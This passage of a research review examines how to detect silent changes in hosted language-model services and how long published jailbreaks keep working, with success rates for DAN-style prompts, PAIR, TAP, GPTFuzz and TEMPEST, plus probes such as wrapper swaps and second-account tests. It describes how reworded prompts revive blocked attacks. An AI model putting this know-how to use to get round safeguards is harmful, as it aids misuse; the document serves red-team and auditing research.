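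More attention went to GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones, which fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. Many readers took this as proof that the model was getting worse. In AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a change in behaviour does not mean the model has lost capability. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and which the developer doesn't repeat. Fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and affects which of those capabilities the model displays in response to a given prompt.

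Narayanan and Kapoor also found a flaw in the test, which in the first version of the paper used 500 numbers, all of them prime. They tried 500 composites and found that the March GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime", while the June version nearly always answered "composite". Neither version did the arithmetic, so with only primes in the test, a change in the usual answer looked like a collapse in ability.

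Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites, and the 84% and 51% come from this larger test. This probably doesn't answer the objection. They drew the composites at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5. A model that used only the last digit, calling these numbers composite and all others prime, would score about 84% on the new test, almost exactly what GPT-4 scored in March. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with small factors to remove this shortcut. The matching scores don't prove that GPT-4 used it, but the test can't rule it out.

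A jailbreak prompt that stops working shows only that the model now responds differently to that prompt. The June GPT-4 presumably still contained whatever information the March version had revealed, and other wording might have drawn it out.

The March and June models were separate snapshots, and OpenAI never claimed they were the same. Kirgis and colleagues provide a later example in which the name stayed the same. They studied how chatbots respond to users who show signs of delusion or mania. Another AI model, Kimi K2, played the user in 20-turn conversations, and graders scored each reply for harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful ones, such as suggesting outside help. In early October 2025 they ran 14 of these scenarios through the API on "gpt-5-chat-latest" and compared the results with those the benchmark's creator had obtained under the same name in mid-August.

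In August the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour, but in October it showed more helpful behaviour than harmful. Both tests also covered GPT-4o, whose results stayed roughly the same. This makes GPT-4o a useful control, because a change in the simulated user or in the grading would probably have shifted its scores too. GPT-5 graded the replies for this comparison, but human graders also found more helpful than harmful behaviour in October, with average scores of 5.05 and 1.95.

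With only 14 conversations per test, the size of the reversal is uncertain, but its direction is hard to dismiss. Kirgis and colleagues go too far in concluding that attention to safety benchmarking is "practically for naught" if behaviour can change this quickly. OpenAI's documentation describes the model name they tested as an alias for whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, so the results could not be expected to stay valid for long.

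Their other comparison, between the API and the ChatGPT website, is more troubling for anyone who monitors one to learn about the other. OpenAI's documentation describes the two API names they used as a way to test ChatGPT's models. Yet GPT-4o scored 12.70 for harmful behaviour through the API and 7.40 on the website, where it was also about 40 times as likely to refer the user to help. For GPT-5, the gap was small and in the opposite direction.

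Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that to judge how large a difference must be before it counts as a change, testers should first compare two samples from the same version, where the true difference is zero. They should then state the smallest change their method could have detected. Chen and colleagues did something close to the first step by giving the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 the same opinion survey twice each. Between runs, 2.8% of the March version's answers changed and 7.0% of the June version's, while 27% of answers differed between the two versions. Kaplan notes that neither Chen and colleagues nor Kirgis and colleagues state how small a change they could have detected.

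Kaplan's experiments give a reason to keep the reasoning setting fixed between tests. He fine-tuned an open-weight reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice that contained a growing share of subtly harmful answers. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked normal even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. A tester who used only the default setting could have missed the change in the weights.

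### Tracking log probabilities

Twenty-turn conversations and hand-labelled replies are too expensive to repeat every hour. Chauvin and colleagues therefore developed logprob tracking, which reduces the test to a single token. Comparing a service at two dates takes five steps:

1. Send the API a prompt consisting of the letter "x", and ask for one token of output together with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. APIs that support this return between 5 and 20 of them.
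2. Repeat the request N times at each date. One request isn't enough, because batching makes the log probabilities fluctuate even when the service hasn't changed.
3. Average each token's log probability over the N replies from each date. If a token is missing from one reply's list, substitute the lowest value in that list, since the token's true value can't be higher.
4. Calculate the average distance between the two sets of means.
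5. Check whether chance could produce a distance that large, using a permutation test.

If ā_i is the mean log probability of token i at the first date, b̄_i is its mean at the second, and n tokens appear in total, the distance in step 4 is

S = (1/n) × Σ_i |ā_i − b̄_i|

In an invented case, three tokens have means of −0.4, −1.6 and −3.0 in June and −0.5, −1.4 and −3.3 in July. The means differ by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so S is 0.2. For the permutation test, the tester pools all 2N replies, divides them at random into two groups of N, and recalculates S. If the service hasn't changed, the dates are arbitrary labels, and the random groups should differ about as much as the real ones. The p-value is the share of random divisions with an S at least as large as the real one. If only four in 1,000 divisions reach 0.2, p is 0.004, and the tester concludes that the service probably changed.

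Sending a model the single letter "x" can reveal a change that also affects its medical advice or refusals, because most modifications, such as fine-tuning or storing the weights at lower precision, alter weights throughout the model and so slightly shift its predictions for almost any input. The log probabilities show these shifts directly, but a caller who sees only text would miss most of them, since the most likely token usually stays the same.

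To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 slightly altered versions of five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned some for 1 to 512 steps and deleted weights or added random noise in others. They then calculated how often a test on an altered model gives a larger distance than a test on the original. A useless method would score 0.5 and a perfect one 1. Logprob tracking scored 0.915. Asking 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and comparing the accuracy on each question scored 0.878, with overlapping confidence intervals, so the gain in detection over an ordinary benchmark is modest. At GPT-4.1's prices, though, testing every hour would cost $332 a year with the algebra questions and 14 cents with logprob tracking.

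### The field study

Because the test is so cheap, Chauvin and colleagues could run it on 189 real endpoints (each one model as served by one provider) from ten providers. They queried each endpoint hourly, over more than four months in total, and collected 1.7 million responses.

They had no list of real changes to check their detections against, so they set a strict threshold. For each endpoint they compared one run of 24 hourly samples with the next, and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 changes per endpoint per year.

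Of the 37 changes, 34 were on open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights of these models, but a provider that hosts one can still compress it, change the software or edit the prompt template. Fireworks had nine suspected changes on 14 endpoints, Chutes 11 on 71, Nebius seven on 36 and Lambda six on 18. To reproduce an attack on an open-weight model reliably, a researcher has to run the weights privately, because using someone else's copy has most of the same problems as using a closed service.

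The monitor flagged no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. At the sample's average rate, it would have flagged about six, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though at least one of the endpoints was a dated snapshot that OpenAI had promised not to change. Microsoft's Azure, which also hosts GPT-4o, had one suspected change to that model between June and December 2025.

Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers in June and July 2025 about earlier suspected changes, and none confirmed any. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said that they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Many of the 37 changes are probably genuine, given the strict threshold, but at least one may have been trivial. On a Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial edit to the tokenizer, the software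 that converts between text and tokens.

The strictness also limits how reassuring the OpenAI result is. An S of 1.0 means that a typical token's probability rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning in the laboratory, but the field study would not have counted a change that small. For OpenAI, it found only that no large shift occurred in the first token after "x".

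Most services don't allow this test. Chauvin and colleagues surveyed OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many providers, and found that only 164 of the 710 endpoints they could reach returned log probabilities. Neither Anthropic nor Google was among the ten providers in the field study, so it contains no evidence about Claude or Gemini served by their own developers. Providers can also restrict access later. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models called through OpenRouter, which made the one-token test impossible there, although OpenAI's own API still allowed it.

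### Tests that need only text

Several other methods work on services that return only text. The most general is model equality testing, or MET, by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin. A tester collects replies to a set of prompts on two dates and counts the positions at which the text of each pair of replies differs. If replies from different dates differ more than replies from the same date, the service has probably changed. In the version that Chauvin and colleagues tested, with 25 prompts and replies of up to 50 tokens, MET scored 0.670 on their altered models and would cost $146 a year to run hourly. It reliably detected deleted weights only when half of them were gone, whereas logprob tracking detected the loss of one in a thousand.

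MET is insensitive to small changes because the randomness of ordinary sampling hides them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that avoids this problem by using "border inputs", which are prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely.

A model with two tied tokens picks each half the time. Suppose an update raises the logit of one by 0.1. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 52.5%, which would take thousands of samples to notice. At temperature 0.1 it rises to 73%, and at temperature 0.01 to more than 99.9%, so a few samples are enough. If one token had started with a much higher logit than the other, the model would have picked it every time at low temperature, before and after the update. The paper proves that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from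 almost any small change grows without limit if the top tokens are tied, and vanishes if they aren't.

To find border inputs, the tester sends many random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature available and keeps those that produce more than one answer. On most of the commercial APIs in the study, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. The tester then records how often each answer appears and checks later whether the proportions have changed. Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 131 endpoints from 34 providers. On their collection of altered models, they report that B3IT performs about as well as methods that use log probabilities and costs one-thirtieth as much as the next-best text-only method.

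At temperature 0, the method depends on batching noise, which also makes attacks harder to replay. A server with batch-invariant software would give the same answer to a near-tie every time, so the tester would have to find border inputs at a slightly higher temperature.

The rank-based uniformity test asks a different question, namely whether an API is serving the open-weight model that it claims to serve. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, assume that the tester has a trusted local copy of that model. For each prompt the tester gets one reply from the API and many from the local copy. The local copy then scores every reply by how unexpected its tokens are. If both models are the same, the API's reply is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of local replies. Over n prompts its percentile ranks r should therefore be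 spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the test measures departures from this with the Cramér–von Mises statistic,

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ_i [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r_(i)]²

where r_(i) is the i-th smallest rank. The squared terms are all zero if the ranks are perfectly even, and they grow if the ranks bunch together.

With the same number of API calls, this test beat the statistic behind MET at detecting compressed weights, fine-tuning, replacement of the whole model and a hidden system prompt that encouraged jailbreaks. It also works with ordinary user prompts, so a dishonest provider can't easily recognise the test and answer it with the genuine model. But outsiders can't use the test on Claude, because nobody outside Anthropic has a local copy of it.

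For closed models, the tester needs a trusted endpoint for comparison instead. Such a comparison is useful to researchers who reach a model through a relay, a third-party service that passes requests on to the provider and could substitute a cheaper model. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask the relay to make simple choices, such as picking a number or a colour, and compare its pattern of answers with that of the official API. An audit takes 250 requests and costs between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents if the tester already has the official API's answers. Detection rates were high across 240 pairings of 16 models, including some as recent as Claude Sonnet 5.5. However, these were complete substitutions, which are easier to detect than a light retraining of the same model.

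| Method | What the tester needs | Reported cost | Reported sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Log probabilities for one token, from both dates | $0.14 a year, hourly | Detects one step of fine-tuning |
| MET | Text from both dates | $146 a year, hourly | Misses most small changes |
| B3IT | Text at very low temperature, from both dates | One-thirtieth of the next-best text-only method | Close to methods that use log probabilities |
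| Rank-based uniformity test | Text, plus a local copy of the model | One API call per prompt, plus local computing | Better than MET's statistic with equal API calls |
| Relay audit | Text, plus a trusted endpoint | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit | High for complete substitution |

The last two rows come from separate experiments with different models and different kinds of change, so the table doesn't rank all five methods.

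### What these tests miss

Detecting a change doesn't reveal its cause. Chauvin and colleagues don't try to distinguish new weights from new hardware, because either can affect reproducibility. Miao and colleagues found that altering the system prompt or the sampling settings can trigger their alarm even if the model hasn't changed. If a monitor flags a change on Tuesday and a jailbreak stops working on Wednesday, the operator may have fixed the weakness, or it may have moved the model to different chips and separately tightened a filter.

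The tests can also miss faults that affect only some requests. Suppose 16% of requests go to a faulty server, as in the worst hour of Anthropic's routing bug. The average log probabilities then move only 16% of the way towards the faulty server's values. S would exceed the field study's threshold of 1.0 only if the two servers' values differed by more than 6, so that a typical token was over 500 times more or less likely on one than on the other. Sticky routing makes detection even less predictable, because all of the monitor's requests might go to healthy servers.

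Four of the five methods also need a record of how the service, or a trusted endpoint for the same model, behaved at the earlier date. A researcher who becomes suspicious only after a replay fails usually has no such record and can't create one. The rank-based test doesn't need one because it compares the service with a local copy of an open-weight model, which doesn't change.

For research on jailbreaks, the most serious gap concerns filters and routers that act only on flagged requests. Zhu and colleagues describe a provider that sends some requests to a different model with a formula that fits safety routing just as well:

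P_service(y | x) = (1 − q(x)) × P_named(y | x) + q(x) × P_other(y | x)

Here P(y | x) is the probability of reply y to prompt x, and q(x) is the chance that the service passes the prompt to the other model. For the letter "x", q is almost certainly 0. For a jailbreak meant to produce malware, it may be close to 1. An operator could raise q from 0 to 1 for every cybersecurity attack in the literature, and logprob tracking would not detect the change. It would also miss a filter that blocks a harmful reply after the model has written it, since the single token that follows "x" contains nothing harmful to block.

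Longer harmless prompts would not help, because a tester monitoring a filter has to keep sending prompts that trigger it. On OpenAI's services, those prompts could also set off the account-wide checks, so the monitoring itself may change how the service treats the tester.

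## How long do attacks keep working?

The only sure way to learn whether a jailbreak still works is to try it again. Four groups of researchers tested attacks on successive versions of OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. Some attacks kept most of their success for seven months or more. Others stopped working almost overnight, but usually because OpenAI had replaced the whole model. People who work with jailbreaks often assume that a published one stops working within weeks because the operator reads about it and blocks it, but these results don't support that as a general rule. The models tested are now several generations old, so the measured success rates are only of historical interest.

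The answer also depends on whether "the attack" means a saved prompt or the method that produced it.

### Public prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. They grouped similar prompts into "communities", took 55 prompts from the 11 major ones, and combined each with 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, on subjects from malware to financial advice. Their 107,250 samples work out to five tries per pair. They then tested the prompts on three dated snapshots of GPT-3.5, which makes this a replay.

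*All in How You Ask for It* (Takemoto, 2024) used the same 390 questions and three snapshots but counted successes differently. Takemoto sent each question with 24 of the public prompts and recorded a success if any got an answer. He also re-ran a new attack method on each snapshot, in which the target model itself rephrases the question, with up to 25 attempts.

In the table, the first three columns of percentages come from Shen and colleagues and the last two from Takemoto.

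| GPT-3.5 snapshot | Plain question | 55 public prompts, average | Best of the 55 | Any of 24 public prompts | Method re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 77.2% | over 80% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 66.1% | over 80% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 51.3% | 81.0% |

The public prompts worked about as well on the June snapshot as on the March one, at least by the first study's count. This fits what Chen and colleagues found for GPT-3.5 over the same months. By November the average success rate had fallen sharply, and 39 of the 55 prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time.

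By the November snapshot, adding a jailbreak had become counterproductive. The service answered plain questions about 42% of the time, but answered the same questions inside a jailbreak only about 10% of the time. It was apparently reacting to the jailbreak's wording, since it refused even harmless questions inside the same jailbreak.

Shen and colleagues also tested 129 prompts from smaller communities, and three of these still succeeded more than 80% of the time in November. The average success rates of the popular prompts and these more obscure ones were fairly close (10.3% and 16.2%), so OpenAI may not have simply collected the popular prompts and missed the rest. OpenAI did not explain what it had changed.

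The two studies' percentages are not directly comparable. Shen and colleagues found that the November snapshot answered plain questions in 41.6% of tries. Takemoto asked it each of the same questions 25 times, and only 34.4% got an answer even once. With the same judge and settings, this would be very unlikely, because the share of questions answered at least once can't be lower than the average share of tries answered. The most likely explanation is that Takemoto's judge was much stricter. Each study used its own judge throughout, so the trends within each study are more reliable than the percentages themselves.

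### The drop of 16 February 2024

Three snapshots in eight months can only show that a prompt stopped working sometime between two of them. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested more often, trying 12 attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks from January to August 2024. It accessed the models through OpenAI's API and used 160 forbidden questions, with GPT-4 as the judge.

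The sharpest change on GPT-3.5 came on 16 February, when every attack except PAIR became less successful. Hand-written prompts largely stopped working, as did most attacks that disguise a request by encoding or translating it. PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzz (which randomly varies hand-written templates) held up fairly well.

Chu and colleagues queried the alias "gpt-3.5-turbo", which OpenAI moved on 16 February from the June 2023 snapshot to a new one from January 2024. A tester who saw only these results might wrongly conclude that OpenAI had fixed most of a dozen attacks in one day.

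Results on tests unrelated to jailbreaks also changed abruptly in the same week. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023, later extended) tested the alias every week on ordinary classification tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence was positive or negative. Between 12 and 19 February 2024, accuracy on unaltered text fell in three of the five sets of tasks, rose in one and hardly moved in the other. A new model explains this more simply than a series of fixes for particular jailbreaks. OpenAI may well have trained the new snapshot to resist known attacks, but the timing of the drop followed its release schedule.

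The model name in the API call therefore determined when an attack stopped working. Suppose three customers were using the same public jailbreak in autumn 2023. The first switched to the November snapshot when OpenAI released it, and would probably have seen the jailbreak fail immediately. The second used the alias, which pointed to the June snapshot until February, so the jailbreak would have kept working until then. The third called the June snapshot by name and would have seen no change on either date. All three could truthfully have said they were attacking GPT-3.5, but they would have reported very different lifetimes for the jailbreak.

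The GPT-4 results are the clearest evidence that attacks can keep working for longer than a few weeks. The model's alias pointed to the June 2023 snapshot throughout the study. That snapshot was seven months old when the fortnightly tests began and fourteen months old when they ended, and Chu and colleagues saw only minor declines in two of the 12 attacks. Results still fluctuated slightly, even though the snapshot's name stayed the same. In the main test, PAIR succeeded on 80% of questions and TAP on 71%.

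In their account of the fortnightly tests, Chu and colleagues don't specify whether PAIR and the other adaptive methods wrote new prompts each time or reused old ones. Stable results for these methods are therefore limited evidence about replays, since they might mean that saved prompts kept working or that the methods kept finding replacements. This doesn't affect the hand-written prompts, which were fixed text.

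### Attacks that recover

A model's resistance to an attack can weaken again after an update, so an attack that fails on one version may work on a later one. Liu and colleagues ran GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP against GPT-3.5 snapshots from June 2023, November 2023 and January 2024. The November snapshot refused most often. The June snapshot was easier to jailbreak, and so was the January one, which came less than three months after November's.

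OpenAI moved the alias directly from the June snapshot to the January one, so only customers who switched to each new snapshot by hand would have seen the attacks weaken and then recover.

GPT-3.5 was not the only model whose later versions were sometimes easier to attack. Of the four GPT-4 versions that Liu and colleagues tested, the January 2024 preview resisted all three methods best, but its April successor was the weakest against GPTFuzz. Among the smallest of the open-weight Llama models, Llama 3 resisted all three methods less well than Llama 2. With GPT-4o, as expected, the latest version, from November 2024, was the most resistant overall.

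Liu and colleagues point to new safety systems, which OpenAI announced at about the same time, to explain why the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was so hard to jailbreak. Another possible explanation is that this version was bad at following instructions, which may have included a jailbreak's instructions. In their tests, it labelled unaltered sentences as positive or negative correctly only 18.9% of the time, compared with 87.4% and 74.2% for the other two versions. Guessing would give about 50%, so misjudged sentences can't be the only reason for the low score. The model often failed to answer in the required format. If this weakness also made it hard to jailbreak, OpenAI could have made the attacks work again in January merely by making the model better at following instructions.

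Neither explanation has direct evidence. The studies also disagree about plain harmful questions. Liu and colleagues found that the November snapshot refused them more often than neighbouring snapshots did, while Shen and colleagues found that it refused them about as often as earlier ones. The studies used different questions and judges, so the disagreement may not mean much.

The recovery was in attack methods, which adapt to the model they target. Some saved prompts probably recover too on a changing service, but showing this would require replaying one fixed set of prompts on all three snapshots.

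### Why saved prompts fade faster than methods

Takemoto's experiment is the most useful comparison of replays and re-runs because both had almost the same number of attempts, with 24 saved prompts per question in the replay and up to 25 new ones in the re-run. Between March and November, the replay's success rate fell by 26 percentage points while the re-run's stayed above 80%, a difference that extra attempts alone can't explain.

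Part of the difference comes from selection, because people save the prompts that worked. When a model changes, some prompts that used to fail will start to succeed, but a collection of past successes contains few of those, so its success rate can fall much further than it can rise.

Saved prompts may also fit one model better than another. Takemoto tested this by having one model rephrase questions intended for a different one. Against GPT-3.5, the method succeeded 81.0% of the time when GPT-3.5 did the rephrasing and 65.1% when Google's Gemini Pro did it. Against Gemini Pro, the figures were 83.3% with its own rephrasing and 67.1% with GPT-3.5's. Each model's rephrasing worked better against itself than the other model's did, which a difference in general rephrasing ability would not by itself explain.

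Attack methods differ in how much less effective their prompts are on a model they weren't written for. Chu and colleagues used several methods to write prompts on Vicuna, a small open-weight model, and then sent them to other models. Sending a Vicuna prompt to GPT-4 is much like sending a prompt written for last year's version of a service to this year's. PAIR succeeded on GPT-4 80% of the time with prompts developed on GPT-4, but only 40% of the time with prompts from Vicuna, barely more than the 38% for plain questions. LAA, which adds an ending found by search to a fixed template, fell only from 74% to 71%.

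This evidence suggests that LAA's saved prompts will outlast PAIR's when an operator updates a model, but the order will probably reverse if the operator adds a filter. Chu and colleagues also tested the attacks against eight defences and averaged the results over eight models. With all eight defences switched on, LAA's success rate fell from 85% to zero, and PAIR's fell from 61% to 17%. Prompt-Guard, a single small filter, cut GPTFuzz's success rate from 55% to 1%, but PAIR's only from 61% to 53%.

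LAA and GPTFuzz both start from human-written templates, so their prompts resemble one another and a classifier can learn to recognise them. PAIR's prompts are more varied. A template that works on many models helps an attacker only while nobody is trying to detect it. GPTFuzz held up quite well when OpenAI changed its model in February 2024, but it was almost useless against Prompt-Guard. A ranking of attacks by durability therefore has to state which part of the service changed.

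A small change to a saved prompt can sometimes make it work again. After the collapse in November 2023, Shen and colleagues slightly altered the public prompts in several ways, which raised their average success rate from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the kind of change. The strongest prompt's rate rose from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. The average prompt needed seven to ten alterations to beat its old rate, so some of the gain comes from having more chances. Even so, whatever OpenAI changed seems to have depended heavily on exact wording. In such a case, replaying a saved prompt can fail completely even though an attacker would need only a few more minutes to get it working.

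But a method's success rate can hold steady in a re-run even if the service has become harder to attack. Suppose each new prompt has a 30% chance of success against the old model and a 10% chance against the new one. If the tries are independent, a method with 25 tries per question would succeed on more than 99.9% of questions before the update and 93% after it. The improvement would be clearer from the average number of tries per success, which rises from about three to ten. Takemoto reports an average of 4.1 attempts per success for the November snapshot, but gives no such figure for March or June. So although the method kept succeeding more than 80% of the time, OpenAI's updates may still have made it less effective.

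Photo cloaking is an example of an attack that cannot be re-run. In 2020 researchers at the University of Chicago released Fawkes, a tool that slightly alters people's photos before they post them online. A face-recognition system trained on the altered photos should learn the person's face incorrectly and fail to recognise them later. Fawkes worked in the team's tests against Microsoft Azure's face-recognition service. In January 2021 the team announced that Azure had changed its model and that the released version of Fawkes had become less effective. They suspected, without confirmation from Microsoft, that the company had trained the new model against Fawkes.

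The Fawkes team released a new version, but it could not protect photos that people had already posted. This problem is central to the argument of *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021). A user alters a photo once, and that alteration has to fool every later model, because the company can keep the photo and wait for better technology. A jailbreak's author, by contrast, can write a new prompt after an update.

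### Newer models

More recent evidence is harder to apply to live services. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) tested TEMPEST, an attack method from earlier that year, on ten newer models from eight companies. TEMPEST holds several conversations with the target in parallel, abandons those that are going badly and changes strategy when the target resists. In earlier tests, its reported success rates were 97% to 100% on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B.

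Young tested ten models with the same 100 harmful requests about eight months after the original publication. Success rates were 96% to 100% on six of the models and 42% to 78% on the other four. On Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, the rate was 97% for the standard version and 42% for the reasoning version. The choice between these two versions thus made more difference than the eight months did for most of the other models.

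This is good evidence that an adaptive method can keep working on later models than those it was built for. It is much weaker evidence about updates to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because Young tested none of them. Most of the ten targets were open-weight models reached through a cloud host, and none had been a target in the original study. To measure whether an attack keeps working on a live service, a study would need to test the same service on two dates.

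The attacking model changed as well. TEMPEST used GPT-4 to write the attacking messages, and Young used DeepSeek V3.1, a much newer model. A stronger attacker might have made up for stronger defences, in which case the method kept working partly because the attacking model had improved. Separating the effect of the method from that of the model would require running both attackers against the same targets.

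DeepSeek V3.1 was both the main judge and one of the ten targets. Young checked its verdicts on 500 conversations with a second judge, Llama Guard 3, and the two agreed 78.8% of the time. In 74 of the disagreements only DeepSeek considered the reply harmful, and in 32 only Llama Guard did. This suggests that some of the successes were false alarms, which weakens the claim that attacks succeed very often, although Young calls it a conservative bias that strengthens the findings. Each request could also produce up to 30 replies, and one reply with the maximum harm score was enough for a success. The rates near 100% are probably somewhat too high, though false alarms alone are unlikely to account for all of them.

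None of these five studies gives a typical lifetime for a jailbreak on a current live service. To measure one, researchers would have to replay the same prompts on the same service at short intervals, starting on the day of publication. They would also have to decide how low the success rate must fall before an attack counts as no longer working. In the study by Shen and colleagues, the success rate of the best public prompt fell from 99.7% to 47.7% between June and November 2023. If tries are independent, an attacker who sends that prompt twice still has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once.

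The choice of prompts would also affect the measured lifetimes. Public collections favour prompts that lasted long enough for people to notice and share them, which makes jailbreaks in general look longer-lived than they are. On the other hand, operators are most likely to block well-known prompts. Shen and colleagues report that one highly effective prompt had been online for more than 240 days, but it may not have worked for all of that time.

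The four older studies also provide narrower evidence than their number might suggest. Three come from the CISPA research centre in Germany and share authors, and Takemoto borrowed questions and prompts from one of them. All four rely heavily on GPT-3.5 and date from a time when OpenAI released new snapshots every few months and kept the old ones available.

The time from report to fix is even less certain. Shen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI and four other organisations, but only one, the research group LMSYS, had acknowledged the report by the time they submitted the paper. The public prompts stopped working on OpenAI's next snapshot of GPT-3.5, but nobody outside the company knows whether the report contributed to the change. To calculate the time to fix, researchers need to know when the operator learned of the attack and when it changed the service in response. They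 know when they sent their report, but usually only the operator knows when, or whether, it acted on it.

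## How can a real fix be told from drift?

A fix differs from drift in the operator's purpose, which nobody outside the company can observe, but outsiders can measure how selective a change is. If a reported jailbreak stops working while the service responds as before to similar attacks, plain harmful questions and harmless requests, an unrelated update is an unlikely cause. If the service refuses all of these more often, the operator may have made a thorough repair, or it may have released a new model for other reasons.

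The fixes that outsiders can confirm most easily are often the least useful. Outsiders can easily recognise a crude block on one prompt as a fix, but they can mistake a repair that stops a whole class of attacks for drift.

### Seven explanations for one refusal

Many jailbreaks consist of a harmful request and a wrapper, which is reusable text around the request that gets the model to answer it. Such a jailbreak can stop working for at least seven reasons.

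| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Replay the saved prompt many times | It still succeeds at about its old rate |
| Block on the exact prompt | Send reworded variants from the same family | The original fails, but the variants work |
| New filter | Check how the refusal arrives, and put harmless requests in the same wrapper | An error or block notice replaces the model's reply, or harmless requests fail too |
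| Broader safety training | Re-run the method, and try other methods | New prompts fail more often, and the model writes the refusals itself |
| General rise in refusals | Send harmless and borderline requests without a jailbreak | The service refuses these more often too |
| Rerouting | Compare the API with the web product, and check which model answered | The attack works wherever the request reaches the named model |
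| Action against the tester's account | Send the same prompt from a second account | It works from the second account |

The first step is to replay the attack prompt enough times to rule out chance, because if it still succeeds as often as it used to, there is no change to explain.

Variants are more useful if the researcher wrote and tested them on the day of the original attack. A variant written after the original attack stopped working has no baseline, so if it fails, the researcher can't tell whether the operator blocked the whole family of attacks or that wording never worked.

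In the account test, the second account should have the same access tier as the first, and the two should take turns sending the prompt within the same hour, so that an update can't affect only one of them. A colleague's established account is better than a new one, which may face looser checks. Opening a new account to get around a restriction may also break the operator's terms. Testing can itself trigger account-wide checks, so it helps to send the same borderline but legitimate question several times at the start of the session and again at the end. If the service consistently answers it at the start and consistently refuses it at the end, the tests in between probably changed how the service treats the account.

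Comparing the API with the web product can show which layer changed, but only if the attack used to work on both. If someone had only tested the attack through the API, its failure on the website may be due to the website's system prompt rather than a change to the service.

Several of these explanations can be true at once. An operator might release a new model whose training included the reported jailbreak, add a filter the same week, and put the tester's account under stricter checks because of all the replays.

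### A harmless sum inside an old jailbreak

One simple test is to keep the jailbreak wrapper and replace the harmful request with a harmless one. Shen and colleagues tried this on the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5, using public jailbreaks that had worked on earlier snapshots. The model refused to answer even benign questions, such as what 1 + 1 equals, inside the old wrappers.

The sum is harmless, so the model must have refused because of the wrapper. A general rise in refusals is an unlikely explanation, because the model answered forbidden questions without the wrapper as often as before. Shen and colleagues suspect an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreaks.

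A full version of the probe compares four kinds of request before and after the change:

| What changed | Plain harmful request | Harmful request in wrapper | Plain harmless request | Harmless request in wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block on the wrapper | Same as before | More refusals | Same as before | More refusals |
| Repair that still considers the request | Same as before | More refusals | Same as before | Same as before |
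| General rise in refusals | More refusals | More refusals | More refusals | More refusals |

The results from November 2023 fit the first row, but Shen and colleagues don't report how the earlier snapshots answered the same sums in the same wrappers. This matters because a wrapper can cause refusals by itself. In one of their examples from before the change, GPT-3.5 wrote a series of campaign emails when asked plainly, but declined when the request came inside a jailbreak that gave it a character with a quite different job. Some of the refused sums might have a similar explanation. Most probably don't, since these wrappers had recently worked on hundreds of forbidden questions, but testing the sums on the June snapshot would have settled the matter.

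The probe also can't show whether the block was in a filter or in the model. Either can react to a wrapper.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, use the opposite swap to find new jailbreaks. Their system separates the wrapper from the request in a suspicious prompt, then combines the wrapper with several other questions known to be harmful. If a model answers those as well, the wrapper is a working jailbreak. A tester could use the same swap to check a suspected fix. If a wrapper no longer works for requests about malware but still works for requests about fraud, the operator has probably tightened its restrictions on malware without blocking the wrapper.

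The harmless sum may be a less useful probe on newer services, because some operators now train filters to let it through. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that the security company Sangfor has updated this way since April 2026. When a new style of jailbreak appears, the system generates about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. It writes the harmless ones in the jailbreak's style too, so that the filter learns not to treat the style alone as dangerous. Such a filter should let the sum through and still block the attack. A refused sum is still good evidence of a block on the wrapper, but the operator may have fixed something even if the service answers the sum.

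### Measuring the fall against other attacks

The four-way comparison shows what kind of change occurred. To estimate how much of a fall in success rate is specific to the reported attack, a tester can use difference in differences, a method from economics. The tester compares the change in the reported attack's success rate with the change in the success rates of comparison attacks that nobody reported.

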